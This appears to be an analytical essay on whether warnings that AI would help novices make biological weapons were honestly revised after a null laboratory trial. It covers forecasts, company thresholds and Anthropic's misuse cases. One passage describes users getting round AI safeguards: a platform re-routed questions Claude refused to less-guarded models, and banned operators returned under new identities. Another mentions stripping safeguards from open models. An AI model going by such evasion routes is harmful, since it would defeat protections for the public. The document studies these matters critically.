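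Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop, but several separate things had gone wrong and nobody was harmed. Olvera concludes that the cult's specialists lacked experience with the particular steps involved. The case is good evidence that money and a general scientific education were not enough at the time. It is weaker evidence about AI, because some of the mistakes were errors of knowledge that a good adviser, which Aum lacked, might have caught.

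Olvera doesn't claim the barrier will last. She expects automated laboratories to take over more of the manual skill that only people now have, and notes that AI can already comment on video of someone working. But existing automated systems serve particular projects, and experts must recalibrate them for each new kind of work. She gives no date by which novices might be able to rely on them, so her argument that AI's contribution is limited "at least for now" is as hard to refute as an undated warning.

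SecureBio viewed the same skills differently. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues objected to treating everything from measuring liquids to diagnosing an unexplained failure as one obstacle. They instead sorted laboratory skills by how long people take to learn them.

| Skill | Time to learn it, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
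| Carrying out a written method in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a method to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which a person can learn within weeks from widely available resources. They add that many methods tolerate a fair amount of error. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year.

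Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most had teachers, and equipment and exercises that someone else had already got working. The Active Site trial is a better check because its participants had eight weeks and no teacher. About 80% learned to measure liquids accurately, well over half grew cells, and fewer than one in five assembled the DNA or produced the virus. This supports SecureBio's estimate for manual techniques and suggests that most novices don't get stuck on moving liquids, which was Olvera's example. But it supports her broader point that long procedures are much harder than their instructions suggest. The result is also compatible with SecureBio's longer estimates, since "weeks to months" could mean more than eight weeks.

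The recount by Rodriguez and colleagues, which SecureBio published nine days after its essay on tacit knowledge, offers some support to both sides. Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 31 made a final attempt that could not have worked, regardless of their lab skill. But of the 29 who made a workable choice, 17 also failed.

It also shows that the line between knowledge and skill is blurred. An experienced biologist would probably have noticed that the model had recommended the wrong materials. Spotting that error takes no manual skill, but a novice can't easily look it up. Jia and colleagues mention "weak tacit knowledge", meaning judgement that experts could in principle write down but often don't. This seems to be the kind of tacit knowledge that language models are most likely to supply.

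Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, also stressed the gap between theory and practice. He said in the Hindustan Times article that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, knowing why a delicate experiment has failed is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone, although language models were helping.

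OpenAI has begun to measure part of that skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI systems interpret raw experimental data. The company wanted to include the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, such as failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, which tests based on pictures from published papers may miss. It reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fell short in some areas. A high score would show that a system can work out from the data what happened in an experiment, but it would take another trial to find out whether a novice given that explanation can make the next attempt succeed.

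### From novices to trained people

Some people worried about AI concluded that Active Site had studied the wrong group. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a novice can use AI to make a virus, people with some training may already have been getting dangerous help for years. On this view, a government that waits for a trial to show that AI helps novices will be warned too late. Not all past attackers were novices. People with graduate degrees led Aum's biological programme, and a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

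This argument was only partly a response to the null result. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 thresholds had both counted help to experts, so some of the attention to experts in 2026 was a return to an earlier concern.

The main objection is that there are far fewer experts than science and engineering graduates, who accounted for most of the increase in risk in Righetti's 2025 model. If AI mainly speeds up people who could already do the work, the danger may grow without the range of capable people widening much. Amodei's 2023 warning was about a wider range of actors, so evidence that experts benefit could justify concern without supporting his claim.

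The evidence on trained people comes mostly from written tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Like Anthropic's earlier trial of attack planning, these results show that people write better plans with AI, but they can't show whether AI would help a biologist get further in the laboratory.

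No published trial up to mid-2026 seems to have compared trained biologists doing laboratory work with and without a language model. Righetti explained that such a trial is difficult because experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could be misused needs more careful oversight. Experts also vary a great deal, so a few unusually good ones could skew the results of a small trial. One way around this is to give each person two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and compare their two results. If AI saved experienced researchers a large share of their time on a harmless task, that would be direct evidence for the claim about experts, while no saving would cast serious doubt on it.

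Anthropic made a strong version of the claim in June 2026, writing in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold, which by then required a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. The two judgements are compatible because a model can help a capable team a good deal without replacing its best scientist. But Anthropic gave no number for "significantly", and outsiders can't run a trial on a version that the company does not release. Well-resourced groups also already have money and probably staff, so even a large benefit to them would be weak evidence of how many more people could carry out an attack.

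### Anthropic's five cases

Three months later Anthropic published evidence of how trained people were using its models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, most of it unrelated to biology. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, summarised the five biological cases. Three concerned how viruses spread and escape immunity, how bird flu adapts to mammals, and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two concerned toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved.

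In one case, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's software for detecting dangerous biological requests blocked the request in May 2026. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request came through another company's AI platform, which gave people access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a question, the platform passed it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities.

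In the bird flu case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using it to plan studies, analyse data, interpret experiments and write. Anthropic thought the work was at an early stage and said the research could help scientists create dangerous strains as well as recognise natural ones. Anthropic's safeguards had kept the researcher from using its most capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones.

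None of this establishes that anyone was making a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and said it could not "assert that they intended harm". Anthropic considered the cases "evidence of capability", but said they could not show that anyone would use that capability to develop a biological weapon.

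Calling these cases "evidence of capability" overstates what they show about uplift. The researchers were already trained, and Anthropic could not observe how far they would have got without Claude. Thousands of messages show that a researcher found the model useful, but a scientist might send as many to an assistant who saved them only a little time. The cases also provide no evidence about novices. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they don't show what is typical.

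Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that the company found about 35 separate research efforts of possible concern in 30 days. Readers can't judge the danger from this count without knowing how much biological research people do with Claude and how many of the 35 efforts were ordinary science. If Anthropic repeated the count in the same way every few months, the results would at least show a trend.

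The cases are more informative about safeguards. They confirm that Anthropic's software blocked some requests and that determined users looked for ways around it. The chikungunya case also shows a limit to what any one company can do, since another model may answer a question that Claude refuses. Amodei's 2023 warning depended on whether "appropriate guardrails" were in place, and one company's guardrails may not meet that condition.

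Some coverage made the report sound more like confirmation of the old warning than it was. In a story about biological weapons, Scripps News quoted Anthropic's statement that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", along with the next sentence, which mentions cybersecurity. In the report, the statement is a heading in the section on hacking, where Anthropic described lone individuals running campaigns that until recently required skilled teams. Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, so they do not support the same conclusion about biology.

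### From chatbots to agents and biological tools

Other warnings in 2026 concerned AI agents, which are language models connected to other software so that they can plan a long task and carry out many of the steps themselves. Biological tools are specialised programs that, for example, predict the effects of a genetic change or design a protein. Using them usually requires expertise in both biology and computing. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes what might happen if agents could operate these tools for people who lack that expertise.

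The Forum separated two dangers. AI might lower the barriers to entry by helping more people use what biology can already do, or it might "raise the ceiling of harm" by helping sophisticated groups create something worse than existing threats. The first concern is close to Amodei's 2023 claim about a wider range of actors. A trial of novices can't support or refute the second, because AI could make the worst attacks more harmful without increasing the number of people capable of an attack.

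The Forum hedges nearly all of its claims about AI with "may" or "could", and the closest it comes to giving a date is "in the near future". Tentative language is appropriate in a document meant to guide research, but the document contains little that could turn out to be wrong. Some of its evidence is also thin. It cites RAND's 2024 red-team study for the idea that agents may help attackers coordinate their work and adapt their plans. That study tested chatbots rather than agents, and it found no significant difference between teams that had chatbots and teams that didn't.

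Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) provided some direct evidence about agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, which tested seven leading models for RAND. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which tool performed a given function. They did worse when they had to decide what a realistic piece of biological work required. They were then given simplified tasks with two tools, one that predicts how viruses might escape immunity and one that designs proteins. The agents could sometimes complete these tasks, but most could not do so every time. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes made while working unsupervised.

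Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail the instructions contained, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks but not reliably, and on one it seemed to make many models perform worse. This is slight evidence against assuming that experts will always gain more than novices. In these tests, much of the difficulty was in operating the software, which extra biological detail did not help with.

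The companies' most advanced models often refused the riskier requests, so the tests may understate what these models could do without safeguards. Lee and colleagues concluded that agents may make biological tools easier for non-experts to use and that this deserves closer testing. No non-experts took part, so the study did not measure uplift. A trial could measure it by giving one group of non-experts the tools alone and another the same tools with an agent, then counting how many people in each group produced a usable design for something harmless.

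Anything designed on a computer would still have to be made physically. The Forum suggests that agents might eventually do some of this through cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. That would get around the novice's lack of manual skill, which Olvera considers the most important obstacle. It may take longer than the Forum implies because, as Olvera also points out, experts still have to calibrate an automated laboratory for each new kind of work.

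## Testing the revisions one by one

People who warned about AI and biological weapons changed their position in six main ways between 2023 and late 2026. The Active Site trial is the bad news to judge most of these changes against. Its participants worked in the laboratory from June to August 2025 and the result came out in February 2026, so a change announced before June 2025 can't have been a reaction to it. The table gives short answers to the four questions from the first section.

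| Revision | Did it come before the trial? | Does it rule out a new result? | Did confidence fall after the null result? | Did the speakers admit the change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From present to future models | Yes, in July 2023 | Only if it has a date | Slightly, among forecasters | Amodei had no change to admit | Honest with a date, immunizing without one |
| From shown uplift to uplift not ruled out | Yes, in October 2024, but after the trials of January 2024 | Only if the company names a result that would clear a model | Unclear | Yes | Honest as a rule for safeguards, immunizing as evidence of danger |
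| From the whole task to partial progress | Partly | Yes, in a longer trial | Yes | Yes | Honest |
| From missing skill to wrong advice | No | Yes, in a repeat with 2026 models | Unclear | Yes | Honest, but untested |
| From novices to trained people | Yes, in 2023 | Yes, but nobody has run the trial | Unclear | Seldom | Honest as a separate claim, immunizing as a defence of the old one |
| From the 2023 date to later ones | No | No | No sign of it | No | Closest to immunization |

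### Later models and a date that passed

It is simple to argue that Amodei was honest. In his testimony, he told the senators to "skate to where the puck is going", meaning they should make policy for the AI of two or three years later. When the 2024 trials found that the models of 2023 gave little help, his defenders could point to later models without changing what he had said. Hong and colleagues included a similar caution in the paper that reported their null result. They noted that newer systems built for biology made fewer errors, and that their findings might not be a suitable estimate of the worst a leading model could do.

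But there will always be a later model, so the reply that a warning is about later models is fair only if the warning has a deadline. Amodei's deadline passed in July 2026. Gopal and colleagues gave no date, so they can always give the same reply, and the charge that they immunized their warning against refutation holds.

The expiry date also lets researchers test the forecast fairly after it has passed. In 2027, they could run a trial with the best models of July 2026, if the companies still make them available. If people using those models did no better than people using only the internet, the forecast was wrong, however good the 2027 models are.

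Amodei's treatment of the date is harder to defend. In January 2026 he put the earliest arrival of "powerful AI" about a year later than he had before, and for biology he wrote only that models were probably "approaching" the dangerous point. The Active Site trial, which Anthropic's staff had helped with, had ended five months earlier. He may have known the result, though there is no evidence that he did.

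His best defence is that he never postponed the biological warning. In the spring of 2026, within the window forecast in 2023, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" its lower threshold. On this view, the forecast came roughly true on time and he had nothing to withdraw. Anthropic's 2023 blog post also left some room for error. *Propaganda or Science* quotes it as expecting the risks in two to three years "rather than five or more". A capability that arrived in 2027 would therefore be late, but still nearer to the forecast than to the "five or more" alternative.

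This defence falls short because significant help is less than "all the missing pieces". One of the best models available in the summer of 2026 still failed nearly half the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of any model from that year. No good evidence therefore supports the literal forecast, though the weaker claim of a "substantial risk" may have been reasonable when Amodei made it. In his January essay he described how the sceptics had changed their arguments but did not assess his own prediction. That omission makes this the closest of the six revisions to immunization. He could correct this in a paragraph by saying whether he thinks the forecast succeeded and by what measure.

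### Acting on doubt

The timing of the "cannot rule out" standard looks awkward for Anthropic. RAND and OpenAI published their trials in January 2024, and neither reported a significant effect. That October, Anthropic began requiring its staff to show that a model was safely below a threshold. A critic could say that Anthropic couldn't demonstrate uplift and so adopted a rule that didn't require it to.

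However, neither trial was large enough to rule out a moderate effect, and OpenAI's had pointed towards one. The rule is also sensible if the burden of safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent. Anthropic openly called its May 2025 safeguards precautionary, and OpenAI admitted two months later that it had no definitive evidence about novices.

Anthropic also looked for evidence that might have contradicted its claim. According to Ho and Berg, the company wrote in its Claude 4 system card that it was unsure how gains on its tests translated into the real world, and that it had funded longer studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skill affect the risk. It would have had little reason to pay for those studies if it had wanted to protect its claim from refutation.

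The texts therefore support honest updating, as long as the standard is used only to decide when to apply safeguards. It becomes a form of immunization when somebody argues that the danger must be real because Anthropic turned its safeguards on, since the safeguards show only that the company was unsure. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have said how far the null result lowered its estimate for novices before it made its stronger claim about Mythos Preview that spring. A much better model could justify a higher estimate overall, but an honest account would also state how much the null result lowered it.

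### Partial progress

Critics distrust a switch from measuring whether people finish a task to measuring how far they get, because a researcher whose main measure fails can nearly always find another that succeeds. Hong and colleagues had not preregistered the analyses that produced their estimate of 1.4-fold uplift and their count of 22 steps.

But before anyone started work, Hong and colleagues had registered an intermediate milestone for each task as a measure of partial progress. More people with AI than without it reached the milestone on every task except producing the virus, where slightly fewer did. Because the milestones came late in each task and missed most early progress, the researchers also counted smaller steps. On those steps, the AI group led throughout the virus task. Whether AI appears to help with partial progress can therefore depend on where in a task the researchers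 measure it.

The researchers reported the failed main measure first, labelled the later analyses as exploratory, and concluded that AI had not substantially increased the number of novices who finished. This was an honest revision, and a longer trial could test the revised claim. Anyone who quotes the 1.4 estimate without its interval or the main result cannot defend the revision in this way.

### Wrong advice and missing skill

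In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues argued that bad advice from the models explained part of the null result and that newer models no longer gave such advice. A sceptic might find this too convenient, because the explanation came after the result and relies on a fault that the industry has supposedly already fixed.

The dates make the recount less suspicious than it looks. Hong and colleagues had reported in February that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group had asked for materials sooner than the internet group but had asked for the right ones about equally often. Rodriguez and colleagues were therefore measuring a problem that had already been described, and they said plainly that their recount complicated the earlier conclusions.

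SecureBio, which helped to produce the recount, had also released the virology test on which o3 outscored 94% of the experts. If the models of that summer advised beginners badly enough to spoil the trial, high scores on such a test were a weaker warning than many people supposed in 2025. A defender can correctly reply that o3 still got most of the questions wrong and that beginners ask worse questions than those on a test. Both points are also reasons to trust test scores less, including the higher scores of 2026.

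Wrong advice was not the only problem. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or how to recognise healthy cells, better by watching someone than by reading. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and people who uploaded more photographs had almost exactly the same odds of success as those who uploaded fewer. Photographs had been proposed as one reason the trial might have understated AI's help, and this comparison does not support that explanation. The comparison is weak, though, because people may have uploaded more photographs when their cells were dying.

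During the trial, the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. This fits both explanations, because a beginner would lose faith in a chatbot if its instructions were wrong, or if they were correct but hard to follow.

The revision counts as honest because repeating the trial with 2026 models could refute it. Nobody has run that repeat yet, and the recount alone does not show that the newer models help novices.

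### From novices to trained people

Critics have some reason to suspect the renewed interest in experts. Anthropic rewrote its threshold in October 2024 around people with a basic technical background, and OpenAI did much the same in April 2025. After the best trial of such people found no significant effect, attention moved to experts, whom the trial had not tested.

But both companies' 2023 thresholds had already covered help to experts, more than two years before the result came out, so nobody invented that concern to escape the trial. In the post he published with the result, Righetti told METR's readers that the trial had directly tested only one kind of threat. He also said that researchers should immediately begin piloting studies of experts, which would put the concern to the test.

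The revision protects the warning about novices from being refuted when someone defends that warning by citing gains among experts. The claims about novices and experts should have separate records.

Some of the people who now stress expertise were never alarmed. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London argued in 2024 that information was only a small part of making a weapon. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, she says that AI can help researchers identify genetic changes that make an organism more dangerous. In her view, it does this by amplifying existing expertise, which is still needed. If she is right, a laboratory trial should find a gain for trained biologists and little for beginners. The Active Site result fits the prediction about beginners, but nobody has tested the one about trained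 biologists.

Specialists drew this distinction carefully when they responded to Anthropic's five misuse cases. Wain-Hobson collected their reactions in *Anthropic Park 2*. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the MIT classroom exercise, wrote that none of the cases was evidence of an imminent attack, although he was very worried about AI that speeds up advanced biology. The virologist Marc Eloit had seen no case in which researchers needed AI, but thought it put the same methods within reach of more people. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from the cases whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme.

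The concern has also moved from chatbots to programs designed for biology. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks reports that about one in a thousand designed proteins worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025, so a small team can now do work that used to be impractical. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford quoted in Enikos' Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited but thinks this could change as specialised models improve. In 2023 Amodei spoke of "AI systems", which could include such programs, but the study behind his forecast was of language models, so success in protein design would not show that he had been right about chatbots.

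### How far the forecasters moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the only place where one can put a number on how people responded to the trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In odds, this is a fall from about 3 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. The odds rule gives the implied weight of the evidence:

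odds after ÷ odds before = 0.0020 ÷ 0.0030 ≈ 0.67

The median moved as though the result was two-thirds as likely if an outbreak was coming in 2028 as if one was not. A likelihood ratio of 1 would have made the result irrelevant, while 0.1 would have made it strong evidence against an outbreak.

The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish and only 5.2% did, so a fall of a third may seem too small. To judge it, one first has to know what the trial showed about uplift. Nine people finished all three core tasks, and four of them had AI. If AI made no difference, about half of all finishers should come from each group. The more AI helps, the more of them should come from the AI group, and the more surprising it is to find only four. These are approximate figures:

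| If AI multiplied success by | Share of finishers expected from the AI group | Chance of exactly four out of nine | Likelihood ratio against no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 50% | 24% | 1 |
| 1.4 | 59% | 18% | 0.74 |
| 2.25 | 70% | 8% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.7% | 0.03 |

The median forecasts implied a 2.25-fold gain. Someone who had considered that gain and no gain equally likely should have lowered their probability of the gain from 50% to about 24% after seeing the trial's results. The trial was therefore fairly strong evidence against the gain forecasters had expected, and very strong evidence against a fivefold gain.

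An outbreak depends on much besides uplift, so the estimate of its risk should move less. Suppose that the same person put the risk at 0.42% if AI more than doubled novices' success and at 0.18% if it did nothing, which averages 0.3% at even odds. After the trial, the average becomes:

(0.24 × 0.42%) + (0.76 × 0.18%) ≈ 0.24%

The figures of 0.42% and 0.18% are invented, but their ratio comes from the survey, in which forecasters said that a fivefold gain in the laboratory would raise the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. A forecaster who gave the trial that much weight should have revised their estimate to about 0.24%. The median estimate moved to 0.2%, which by this measure was slightly too far.

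A harsher calculation uses the number of people who finished. If only a fifth as many novices can do the work as forecasters had thought, the risk from novices using AI should fall by about four-fifths. If that risk made up about 40% of the original 0.3% estimate, the whole estimate would fall to 0.2%. The other 60% would come from laboratory accidents, trained people and states, about which the trial gave little information. A forecaster who had attributed almost all of the risk to novices with chatbots should have ended near 0.06% rather than 0.2%, though expecting much better models by 2028 might justify some of the difference.

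The survey also asked respondents to imagine a repeat in 2026 with newer models in which 5% of the AI group succeeded, and they gave a median risk of 0.3%. The real trial produced almost the same success rate with older models, which should have reassured them less, yet the median fell to 0.2%. Respondents therefore seem to have moved at least as far as they had said they would. However, the institute asked about future trials in both rounds of its survey, and the text of its post does not specify which round the published medians come from. If they come from the second round, the comparison does not test whether respondents revised their estimates as they had predicted.

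More reassuringly, the institute reports that forecasters cut their estimates of whether novices could produce a virus by notably more than they cut their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. That makes sense, because a trial of laboratory ability should affect a claim about ability more than a claim about events.

An earlier survey points to a failure in the other direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts said their estimate would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists, and o3 had already done so. The institute surveyed the later panel after announcing this, yet that panel still started at about 0.3%, even though its question covered a wider range of disasters. Because the panels were different, the comparison doesn't show that any particular forecaster failed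 to revise as promised. But if there was a bias, it was against raising the estimate when AI did well, which one would not expect from people determined to protect an alarming claim.

All of this reasoning treats a median as though it were one person's opinion, and the figure of two-thirds may not describe any individual respondent. Of the 65 people who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median change was therefore zero, so the typical respondent's likelihood ratio was 1.

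Of the 15 best forecasters of the trial, six lowered their estimates, eight made no change and one went up. Their median still fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than the whole panel's, although the result should have surprised them least. The median of 15 estimates is a single person's answer, so it is an even less reliable guide to how the group revised its views. The survey suggests that the group treated the trial as relevant and mostly moved in the right direction, but it doesn't precisely measure anyone's honesty.

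### What the guardrail condition protects

Amodei had warned of danger if "appropriate guardrails" were lacking, and companies then put guardrails in place. If no attack follows, that won't show whether the guardrails prevented one, as Amodei could argue, or there was never any danger, as a critic could argue.

Even without guardrails, a year without an epidemic would be weak evidence that AI is harmless. In Righetti's 2025 model, the yearly risk of an epidemic was about 0.17% without further help from AI and 1.4% with an AI system that had passed both his tests. The chance of a year without an epidemic would therefore be 99.8% if AI were harmless and 98.6% if it were that dangerous. One such year should lower the odds that AI is dangerous by only about 1%, and it would take more than fifty to halve them. Effective guardrails would make each quiet year even weaker evidence.

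The condition rules out one kind of evidence against the claim, but that evidence was never worth much. Tests of models without safeguards can still count against it. Active Site's participants worked on harmless tasks with safety classifiers switched off, so guardrails can't explain that null result. Anthropic's trials of attack planning also used versions of Claude without safeguards, so a null result there would have counted against Amodei's claim too.

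In the written testimony, he also warned that bad actors might get around a company's guardrails by building their own AI, stealing the company's models or adapting powerful open-source ones. The open-source route makes his claim easier to test, because outsiders can remove the safeguards from an open model and run their own trial. It also makes it harder to excuse a failed forecast by pointing to guardrails. If open models could supply the missing knowledge by July 2026, then appropriate guardrails were not in place everywhere, and his forecast would apply to those models in full.

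The condition passes on the first of the four questions because he stated it before any of the trials. His opening statement in Hendrix's transcript omits it, so someone who heard only that statement could reasonably count the years without an attack as weak evidence against his warning.

If years without an attack can't refute the claim, they can't confirm that safeguards prevented an attack either. To show that, a company would need evidence that somebody was trying to make a weapon, that the safeguards stopped them, and that they could not easily have got the same help elsewhere. None of Anthropic's five cases meets all three requirements.

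*The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, handles missing evidence fairly well. It states plainly that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen. It then argues that the question is whether agents lower the practical barriers between a person's intention and the ability to act on it. A trial could answer that question, so the article's position can still be refuted.

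### Whether companies gain from alarm

Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether the latest warnings might be hype before a company goes public, or a distraction from complaints about wealth, power and natural resources. She says she doesn't know and that the truth is probably somewhere in the middle. The War on the Rocks article says that some people have taken insiders' warnings for "a hoax or marketing stunt", but that the threat deserves attention anyway.

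In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn made a related charge, that the charity Open Philanthropy funded research that would give the same result "no matter the state of the world". The Active Site trial is the best answer to that charge. It had a control group. Its advisory board included representatives of two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, and let the researchers publish a result that did not support the warnings.

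Ho and Berg point out that companies also have reasons to play down the danger. By June 2025, four of the eight companies they examined had apparently published nothing about biological tests. If alarm were reliably good for business, more companies would probably have advertised their results.

The companies' spending does not settle the matter either. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a British laboratory that will use AI in medical research and also work to prevent its use in weapons. The British government is adding £100 million. The size of the companies' commitment is some evidence that they did not make up the danger. But the laboratory will also do research they want, and their money may give them influence over the people who assess the risk.

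The argument from incentives can itself become impossible to refute. If critics treat a report of danger as advertising and a report of no danger as concealment, no report could count in a company's favour. Critics should say in advance what an honest company would do differently. It could reasonably be expected to let outsiders design the trial, register the main measure and publish whatever they found.

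The argument should affect how much weight a company's word gets. Suppose a company would announce a worrying result 90% of the time if its model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not. Its announcement should then multiply the estimated odds of danger by only 1.5. If an independent tester would report danger 90% of the time when it exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't, a report of danger from that tester should multiply the odds by nine. This is a good reason to discount Anthropic's private assessments, including the one about Mythos Preview, but not a randomised trial in which the people judging the samples didn't know who had used AI.

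### The sceptics' own revisions

In January 2026 Amodei accused sceptics of retreating from their claim that all the dangerous information was already on Google. Their later objections were that people lack the skill to use it and that hardly anybody wants to use biological weapons.

The dates show that part of this charge against the sceptics is wrong. In November 2023, *Propaganda or Science* already raised objections about both information and other obstacles. 1a3orn cited a paper by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who argued that developing a weapon is a far greater obstacle than knowing the basic science. Lentzos and colleagues made a similar case in 2024. The argument about missing skill was therefore in print well before the models did well on virology tests. The companies had likewise published their concern about experts before the null result.

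The sceptics' argument that skill was the main barrier also implied that a model that knew a great deal would not help novices much in a laboratory. In the summer 2025 trial, it didn't. The sceptics' prediction could easily have been wrong, and it was more accurate than most forecasters' predictions, but the trial's low statistical power limits how much credit they can take.

Sceptics have been less candid about the first objection, that chatbots add nothing to a search engine. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI answered more than three times as many difficult questions correctly as novices with the internet. A sceptic who made that objection in 2023 was wrong about the models of 2025, and should say so before turning to the objection about skill. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, for example, says in El Destape's *¿La IA puede crear armas biológicas?* that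 the internet and automatic translation had already made sensitive laboratory methods easier to obtain, and that AI speeds up the search. He says the real obstacle is still materials, equipment and technical knowledge. He may be right about the obstacle, but saying that AI "speeds up the search" understates the effect Zhang and colleagues measured.

Sceptics can also make the argument about skill unfalsifiable. Jia and colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" has become an umbrella term for any know-how that an experiment requires. A sceptic can then attribute novices' failure to a lack of tacit knowledge and explain their success by saying that the task needed little of it. To avoid this, sceptics should name the skill and predict the result beforehand. They could predict, for instance, that fewer than 10% of novices using the best models of 2026 will complete Active Site's core tasks in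 eight weeks.

The last revision, which shifts the argument from a lack of skill to a lack of attacks, has the weakest support. In the same El Destape article, the biologist François Belloux says that biological weapons are hard to aim and awkward to handle, and that there are much better ways to kill people. This is a reasonable claim about what attackers want, and the rarity of such attacks supports it. But the rarity of attacks doesn't show that people are unable to carry them out, so the claim doesn't rebut evidence about what AI enables people to do.

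It also rests on a record that a few determined people could change. Aum Shinrikyo wanted such weapons and spent heavily on them. Digi24 also describes an alleged plot in India in 2025, in which police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to make the poison ricin. The case is slight evidence that some people who might want such a weapon would now think of asking a chatbot, but it is not evidence of uplift, because nobody has established that the AI contributed anything.
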